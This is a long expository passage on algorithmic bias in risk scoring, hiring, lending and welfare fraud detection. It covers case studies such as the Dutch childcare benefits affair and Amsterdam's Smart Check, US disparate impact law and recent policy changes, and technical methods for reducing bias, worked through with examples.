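By the same arithmetic, the group with higher scores is at a disadvantage when a high score brings a penalty. If a welfare office investigated everyone above 700, members of A would be 1.6 times as likely as members of B to be investigated.

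### People who follow or override scores

In many systems a person makes the final decision, as when police officers check face matches. Suppose a risk score recommends release for 700 of 1,000 Black defendants and 700 of 1,000 white defendants. An audit of the score alone would find no gap. But if judges override 20% of these recommendations for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, they release 560 Black defendants and 630 white defendants.

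A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could still require cash bail. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that racial gaps in bail decisions grew after the law, partly because judges in whiter counties changed their decisions more in response to it. Judges also overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The difference in overrides does not prove prejudice, because judges may have known facts that the court data did not include.

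Experiments avoid that problem by using invented cases. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) asked 340 US judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant described as either relatively poor or relatively well off. Some judges also saw a risk assessment, which was the same for both descriptions. It made judges less likely to jail the well-off defendant and more likely to jail the poor one.

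People can also follow a biased recommendation too readily. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 participants chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters filling a real vacancy, so the effect could be smaller in actual hiring.

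### One vendor, many employers

Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer accepts 50% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. If the employers decide independently, all ten reject 0.1% of group A and 0.6% of group B. If they use the same score and threshold, all ten reject 50% of group A and 60% of group B.

Every employer has an impact ratio of 0.8 in both cases, so auditing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. The average number of acceptances per applicant is also the same, but with shared software the same people get all of them. Real employers probably fall between these extremes, because they set their own criteria even when they buy the same product.

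Separate products can fail the same people. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems for tasks such as speech recognition and found that all the systems got the same cases wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. Stanford research on hiring, described by Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, found that a tool can pass a bias audit on its overall figures while systematically screening out Black applicants.

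### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013 it began using a model that gave applications a risk score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores, as Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, without being told why they had scored high.

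Much of the harm came from the penalties. Officials treated small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, as grounds for reclaiming the entire allowance. Poorer parents received larger allowances, so officials demanded more back from them, often tens of thousands of euros. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

A parliamentary committee condemned the authority's conduct in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority's use of nationality was discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

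The model was only one of the ways families came under investigation. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. A more accurate model would have spared some families, but the repayment rule would still have ruined others over minor mistakes.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules. The newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Wired obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, family situation, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person.

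The reporters changed these inputs and recalculated the scores. Women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch tended to score higher. The model did not use ethnicity, but poor Dutch is a strong sign that someone is a migrant.

A high score could lead officials to search a person's bank statements or visit their home, and to cut their benefits if they found a breach. The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. These did not cover a random sample of recipients, so the data could not show how common breaches were among people the city had seldom investigated. Rotterdam stopped using the model after the city's audit office warned that it could produce biased results.

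Everyone in the ranking was on welfare, so comparing error rates within it could reveal a bias against migrants or mothers, but not that only people with low incomes faced this kind of scrutiny.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race. A lender does this by scoring applicants on their race, or by choosing postcodes to avoid Black borrowers.

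Direct proof of such a motive is rare. In employment cases, a rejected applicant can instead show that they were qualified and that the circumstances suggest discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and the applicant must show that this reason is a pretext. The applicant bears the burden of persuading the court throughout, and that burden is hard to meet when the decision came from a model that nobody designed to discriminate.

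Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that harm one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. It does not require proof of intent. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company had required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

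Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, now divides a disparate impact case into three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
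3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step requires more than evidence of an unequal workforce. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a case against an Alaskan salmon cannery because the workers relied on the different racial mix of its skilled and unskilled jobs without identifying the practice responsible. Congress kept this requirement in 1991, but it changed another part of the ruling by putting the burden of proof in the second step on the employer.

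For a hiring model, the challenged practice might be the score, the threshold or a single question, such as one about gaps in employment. Applicants rarely have the data to tell these apart before a court orders the company to disclose it. In the third step, they could point to an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity between groups, if a search finds one.

The 1991 law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs because of race, so the employer in the earlier example could not equalise selection rates by setting thresholds of 600 for group A and 580 for group B. A lawful change, such as replacing the test or training the model on a better label, has to apply to everyone.

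### Why poverty has little legal protection

Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act covers the same five traits plus disability and family status, as Samad and colleagues note. Neither law lists income, education or social class. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that unequal treatment based on wealth does not require the close constitutional scrutiny given to race.

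A poor white applicant therefore usually has no federal claim against a model that gives lower scores to people from poor areas. A poor Black applicant may have one, but only if the model harms Black applicants more than others, and the link between race and poverty can be too weak to prove that. If 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants are poor, a model that rejects every poor applicant and nobody else selects 70% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule.

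Exceptions include the federal law on credit discrimination, which protects people whose income comes from public assistance, and laws in some states that forbid landlords from rejecting tenants because they use a housing voucher.

### The SafeRent settlement

Mary Louis, a Black woman whose housing voucher would have covered much of her rent, was turned down for a flat after SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. She and others sued in Massachusetts in 2022, arguing that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the value of vouchers, and that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

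A thin or poor credit record may help a landlord assess a tenant who pays the whole rent, but it matters less if a public agency pays most of the rent. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the score measured the right thing, as with the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness.

In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for voucher holders unless independent fair-housing experts had validated it. The company denied wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was unlawful.

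### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent hiring case is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to Sellers, Mobley says companies using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. Workday sells software to employers and does not hire these applicants itself, so the case tests whether a vendor can be liable. In 2024 the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim.

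In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the remaining claims. Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law did not cover people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state. Lin disagreed because the company had allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she had called Workday's argument "odd" at the hearing because it might expose the company to the laws of every state and country where applicants live.

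Lin also declined to dismiss a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 can continue.

At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. Nobody has yet proved that the software disadvantages any group. Rejection within minutes suggests automation, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, could work just as fast. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools. That figure indicates how many people the case could affect, but not how many the software treated unfairly. Workday says its products consider only qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

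Applicants in a second lawsuit, filed against Eightfold AI in January 2026, do not need to prove bias. They allege that the company compiles scored profiles of applicants from sources such as social media. They argue that these profiles are consumer reports, like credit reports, so the law entitles people to know about them and correct mistakes (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*).

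### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The aim was to end such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", in the words of the order quoted by Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Several agencies have since acted on it:

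- In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules for organisations that receive federal money, on the ground that the underlying law bans only intentional discrimination.
- In 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its rule on disparate impact. Samad and colleagues, writing before any final rule, note that administrations have rescinded and restored this policy since 2013. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.
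- On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

The EEOC has also withdrawn or moved to withdraw much of what employers and investigators use to detect unequal outcomes. It voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. On 8 December 2026 it voted two to one to end large employers' annual reports on their workers' race and sex. Seyfarth, a law firm, calls these reports the government's most comprehensive source of such data. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the reports seldom proved discrimination by themselves but helped investigators decide where to look. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, says investigators can still subpoena the data.

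The commission also planned to drop the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reported that the commissioners approved it on 8 December.

Title VII remains in force despite these changes. Crowell & Moring advise employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact, because the June opinion does not have the force of law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state claims can also still be brought. In practice, applicants must increasingly bring cases themselves, with less public data to support them.

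### The case for and against disparate impact liability

The Office of Legal Counsel objects mainly that the doctrine pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every qualification affects some protected group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit may try to balance their results by race. The office's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

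The office would narrow the doctrine rather than eliminate it, limiting liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In the second step, an employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that tests and background checks are related to the job. In the third, applicants would need specific evidence that an alternative works equally well.

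Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, two law professors, reject this reading in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not demand racial proportionality, because an employer can keep a justified practice whatever its results. They also say the office ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions and gives no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

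New Haven shows that the pressure can be real, but we can't tell from one city's decision how common such reactions are. Employers can also respond by removing a useless requirement, which involves no racial preference. Much depends on how strict the second step is. If employers had to prove the value of every test to a very high standard, many might find it cheaper to balance their results, whereas accepting any rational purpose would allow almost any model that predicts something useful.

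The choice matters especially for algorithms because a mislabelled outcome or a thin credit file can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and a rule based on likely intent would miss most such cases. The health algorithm had a rational purpose, since predicting cost is useful to an insurer, but changing the label it predicted removed most of the measured bias. The third step is meant to identify alternatives of this kind.

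### State and city rules

States have moved in the opposite direction. On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance that disparate impact remains enforceable under federal law and their own, Mills reports. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut has required employers since October to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. In August, California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying on software alone to dismiss or discipline workers.

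New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them independently audited each year, publish a summary and give candidates ten business days' notice. The audit calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age, disability or class. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

For tools that produce scores, the audit calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone tested. This can hide the effect of a high threshold. In the earlier example, the median is 490, and 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above it, a ratio of 0.85. If an employer hires only people who score above 700, the ratio is 0.61.

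For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the law lets employers judge for themselves whether their software is covered.

Enforcement was also weak, and the state comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Mills reports that the city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

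### The European Union

EU equality law has a concept close to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone brings a claim. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, the problem that Wilson and colleagues observed.

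These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

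## Reducing bias in the data and in training

Developers can reduce bias before a model makes any decisions by changing the data it learns from, the goal of its training, or the choice among finished models. Each method in the table uses people's group membership during development, but none needs it for the people the finished model scores, so a lender can apply the model without asking applicants about their race or class.

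| Method | What it changes | How it uses group membership | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Who is in the dataset | To find out who is missing | Money, time and privacy |
| Reweighing | How much each record counts | To calculate the weights | Noisier estimates |
| Constrained training | The training goal | To measure the gap between groups | Some accuracy |
| Adversarial training | The information the model keeps | To train a second model | Loss of useful information |
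| Worst-group training | Which errors matter most | To calculate each group's error | Some average accuracy |
| Search among models | Which finished model is used | To compare the candidates | Training many models |

### Collecting more representative data

More data from a group helps when a model has had too few examples of it, but not when the labels are biased, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two imaginary engineers. The returns also diminish, because random error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many people.

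Balancing training data across ethnic groups does not guarantee equal error rates. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on two datasets, one balanced across four ethnic groups and a larger, unbalanced one. On the BFW test set, the Gini coefficient for false matches (higher means less equal) was 0.44 with the balanced data and 0.82 with the unbalanced data. On the RFW test set, it was 0.64 with both. The RFW result is weak evidence because its coefficients move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if there were only 11 false matches across the four groups.

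Sometimes the data leave out people whom an earlier system turned away. To collect the missing data, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. Some of these borrowers would default, and the lender would have to absorb the losses.

### Reweighing the records

Reweighing, a method from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, leaves every record unchanged but alters how much it counts in training:

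w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually have it. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, and 30 people in the first and 10 in the second have the favourable label. Half the people are in the second group and 40% of everyone has the favourable label, so if the two were unrelated, 20% of the records would combine them. Only 10% do, so these records get a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2.

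| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, favourable | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| First group, unfavourable | 20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Second group, favourable | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |
| Second group, unfavourable | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

After weighting, 40% of each group has the favourable label. The method needs little computation and works with most training software. But it removes the whole difference between the groups, so if part of that difference is real, the model will overestimate the second group's chances. The ten favourable records in that group also count as 20, so one unusual person among them has twice the influence.

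### Changing the goal of training

Constrained training minimizes total error, as ordinary training does, but limits the gap between groups. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2018 how to do this with ordinary software. Their algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty on the gap if it is too large, and trains again with new weights on the examples. The final system chooses at random among the models trained along the way for each decision, so two identical applicants can receive different decisions.

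Suppose a lender has two equally large groups and approves A more often than B. Training minimises

error rate + λ × (selection rate in A − selection rate in B),

where λ is the penalty. Let r be an applicant's chance of repaying, and p the chance, judging by the permitted features, that the applicant belongs to A. The best model then approves anyone for whom

r > 1/2 + λ(2p − 1).

With λ at 0.05, an applicant whose features suggest a 90% probability of belonging to A needs a 54% chance of repaying, while one with a 10% probability needs only 46%. The model never receives anyone's group, but it uses proxies for group to hold applicants to different standards, so a member of B whose record looks typical of A faces the stricter one. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley criticised such methods on this ground in 2018.

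Adversarial training uses a second model that tries to work out people's group from the first model's scores or internal features. The first model minimises

prediction error − α × (second model's error in identifying the group),

so it gains whenever the second model fails. A high α can remove information that the prediction needs. The removal may also be incomplete. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tried it on text in 2018, and a new classifier could still recover writers' demographic traits after the original adversary had failed.

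Worst-group training minimises the error of the group with the highest error. The process calculates each group's error, gives more weight to the group doing worst, adjusts the model and repeats. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that this raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. They had to stop their networks from memorising the training examples, because a network that gets every example right has no errors left to reduce in any group.

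### Separating lookalikes in face recognition

Face recognition software compares pictures with each other, but developers usually train it by comparing each picture with a typical template for each person. This training does little to separate the rare pairs of different people whose templates are very similar, and those pairs cause the false matches at a high threshold.

Linghu and colleagues added a contrastive goal, which pulls pictures of the same person together and pushes pictures of different people apart. In the version that worked most consistently, the strangers are the ten most similar pictures of other people from the same ethnic group. If there is one other picture of the same person, the added loss is

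−log [e^(64 × same-person similarity) / (e^(64 × same-person similarity) + sum over strangers of e^(64 × similarity))].

A stranger with a similarity of 0.5 adds about 600 times as much to the sum as one with a similarity of 0.4, so training concentrates on the closest lookalikes.

The table compares ordinary training with this version on BFW and on VGGFace2, a test set with unequal groups. Both methods used the balanced training data.

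| Test set and network | Same-person pairs recognised | Gini, false matches | Gini, missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW, smaller network | 76.6% → 77.4% | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| BFW, larger network | 78.0% → 79.9% | 0.64 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| VGGFace2, smaller network | 87.0% → 87.2% | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| VGGFace2, larger network | 87.9% → 88.0% | 0.87 → 0.80 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

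Only one of the four reductions in the inequality of false matches is large, but none made recognition less accurate. The researchers set each threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so on BFW a lower coefficient means a smaller gap. Training took less than 1% longer, but it requires ethnicity labels for the training pictures, and WebFace260M, a much larger public dataset, lacks reliable ones.

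### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants, one might wrongly reject 60 good borrowers from a minority group and the other only 20. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that developers can often build many equally accurate models and choose the one with the least disparate impact. In a US disparate impact case, that model could serve as the less harmful alternative.

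*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) tested how much simple retraining can reduce bias. Using public data on income, employment and mortgages, the researchers trained thousands of models that differed only through chance, such as which records fell into the training set. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

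Critics of searching for less discriminatory models ask when a company may stop. If models come from the same random process, the chance that the next one beats all t earlier ones is 1/(t + 1), or 1.6% after 60 models. In experiments by Hays and colleagues, each further model after about 60 reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. They provide a formula for an upper limit on the expected gain, which a company could show a court. Their datasets had 3,000 records each, and they expect less variation with the hundreds of thousands that lenders use. Retraining is also only one way to change a model. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a direct audit of whether any better model exists.

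Lenders often search for less discriminatory models by dropping features, which works less well than automated search. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others in US lending, and most of those who described a search said they removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results*, which compared tools for lenders, found that dropping the features blamed for a disparity did not produce less discriminatory models and often made predictions much worse. Automated searches did better than dropping features or reweighing, though making models fairer sometimes made them somewhat less accurate.

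Legal fears are one reason lenders use the weaker method. Many keep race data away from the people who build models because they worry that using it in training would count as disparate treatment. One engineer told Black and colleagues that model builders learned only that they had to change a model, not what the test had found. Another lender lets model builders run an automatic bias check but limits the number of attempts so that they cannot infer applicants' race from the results.

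Lenders also disagree about how much accuracy they can give up. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some lenders accept an alternative model within one or two percentage points of the current one, while others accept one that still outperforms an older version. Interviewees also described some modellers who would accept no loss of accuracy.

This question ended in deadlock at Upstart, whose software assesses loan applicants for lenders. In 2020, Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports no evidence that any single feature acted as a close proxy for race, but it does report a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. Relman Colfax also found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap without creating new disparities for other groups.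 Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so Relman Colfax asked Upstart to run the same search in future.

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on when an alternative model is accurate enough. Suppose the current model scores 80% on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of one point, and the alternative scores 79.3%. Under the monitor's rule, the alternative is acceptable because its score falls within the current model's margin of error. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. Because both models score the same applicants, the margin of error on the 0.7-point difference might be only 0.2 points, which would make the alternative clearly worse. Upstart's comparison tests more precisely whether a difference exists, but it doesn't show whether 0.7 points matter to the business. If any measurable loss rules out an alternative,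 lenders will rarely adopt one, since they have already tuned the current model to do as well as possible on that measure.

A lender can also narrow a gap in approvals without improving its predictions. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that the usual focus on approval rates and interest rates neglects how accurately a model identifies good borrowers in each group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a real lender, found that the lender's model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Such a lender could narrow a racial gap in approvals while making its predictions for Black borrowers less accurate.

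The pressure to search may now weaken. Participants told Black and colleagues that regulators' examinations drove their work more than lawsuits did, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since adopted its proposal to remove disparate impact from its credit rules.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. They found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found errors, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

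Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam prepared its welfare model with unusual care. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, and consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some features but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

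Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on data from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, officials had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model.

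| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse than Dutch applicants on three of the measures and better on the last. These figures imply that officials judged 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

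By the city's measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one, and men at a 14% higher rate than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly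 on average.

In 2023 the city tested the reweighted model on almost 1,600 real applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be correct. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

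The model probably flagged too many applicants because its training data contained far more cases worth investigating than real applications do, which made the threshold too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The applicants may also have differed from those in the training data, much as patients differ when a medical model is used at another hospital.

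Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, although the team had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm. It had expected the system to save €2.4 million a year. Ending the project protected applicants from a model that had failed its tests, but it also returned them to a process the city had found to be biased. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' bias, then postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

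### Levelling down

Amsterdam could have equalised wrongful flags by flagging more innocent Western applicants. Philosophers call this levelling down, making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many fairness methods achieve equality this way, because they reward a smaller gap between groups regardless of how it is achieved.

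The harm of closing a gap by making a model less accurate for the better-served group is clearest in medicine. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B, and each group has 1,000 patients with cancer. Lowering A's rate to 80% closes the gap, but the model misses 100 more cancers and nobody in B benefits. In a 2022 test of image classifiers, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that several fairness methods lowered accuracy for every group, including the one for which it was already lowest.

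The objection is weaker when places are scarce. If a hospital has 100 places in a nursing programme and gives ten more of them to group B, group A loses ten, but patients in group B receive that care instead. Whether that is fair depends on which patients need it more. An apparent loss of accuracy can also be misleading if the label is biased. After its makers changed the label, the health algorithm predicted spending less accurately but was better at finding sick patients.

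Defenders of equality rules also argue that the rules give developers a reason to improve the worse result, since few would choose to damage a good product. That seems plausible where developers can afford better data, but less so where collecting it would take a year and they could meet the rule in an afternoon by changing a setting.

Reducing bias often makes a model perform worse, but not always. Relman Colfax says that in its experience fairer lending models usually perform somewhat worse on the lender's chosen measure, although Hays and colleagues found many fairer models that were about as accurate. In face recognition, the contrastive method slightly raised the overall recognition rate. A rival method, MixFairFace, made missed matches more equal across groups on the BFW benchmark, but on a larger benchmark it recognised only 73% of same-person pairs, compared with 91% for a model trained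 in the ordinary way.

A correction can narrow the gap between groups just by making results worse for the better-off group, which is called levelling down. To make this visible, developers need to publish each group's error rates before and after the correction. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard of performance for every group instead of equal performance. Worst-group training is similar because it scores a model on its worst-performing group, so making results worse for the better-off group never improves the score. Neither approach limits how large the gap can get, which matters when the groups compete for the same jobs or loans.

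## Reducing bias in outputs, thresholds and prompts

An organisation that buys a finished model often cannot retrain it, but can still change how it uses the model's scores, by moving the decision threshold or referring some cases to a person. With a language model, it can also rewrite the prompt or, if it has access to the model's internal numbers, edit them while the model runs.

### Separate thresholds for each group

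*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to choose a threshold for each group so that error rates are the same for every group. Suppose a lender uses a score that predicts repayment. At each threshold, the lender approves some share of the group's applicants who would repay and some share of those who would default. Plotting these pairs of shares for every threshold gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve is called the AUC. Here are some points on the curves of two invented groups.

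| Defaulters approved | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved, group A | 45% | 60% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Good borrowers approved, group B | 22% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 85% |

The score separates good borrowers from defaulters better in group A than in group B. Hardt and his co-authors define "equal opportunity" as giving good borrowers the same chance of a loan in every group. To approve 80% of good borrowers in both groups, the lender sets a different threshold for each, which also approves 20% of defaulters in A and 40% in B. One fixed threshold per group is enough, because each group has a threshold that approves 80% of its good borrowers.

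Equalised odds also requires the lender to approve the same share of defaulters in each group, so it needs a point that lies on both curves. These curves meet only at their ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. The solution is a lottery in group A. The lender uses an ordinary threshold in B that approves 20% of defaulters and 60% of good borrowers. In A, it uses a strict threshold two thirds of the time and a lenient one the rest of the time:

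- defaulters approved: 2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 50% = 20%
- good borrowers approved: 2/3 × 45% + 1/3 × 90% = 60%.

An applicant in A who scores between the two thresholds therefore has a one in three chance of a loan. An ordinary threshold in A would have approved 80% of good borrowers while approving the same share of defaulters. With the lottery, the lender turns away a quarter of those good borrowers, and nobody in B benefits. Hardt and colleagues argue that losing them gives the lender a reason to collect better information about B.

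They estimated that cost using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers repay. The lender makes the most profit by setting the most profitable threshold for each race.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

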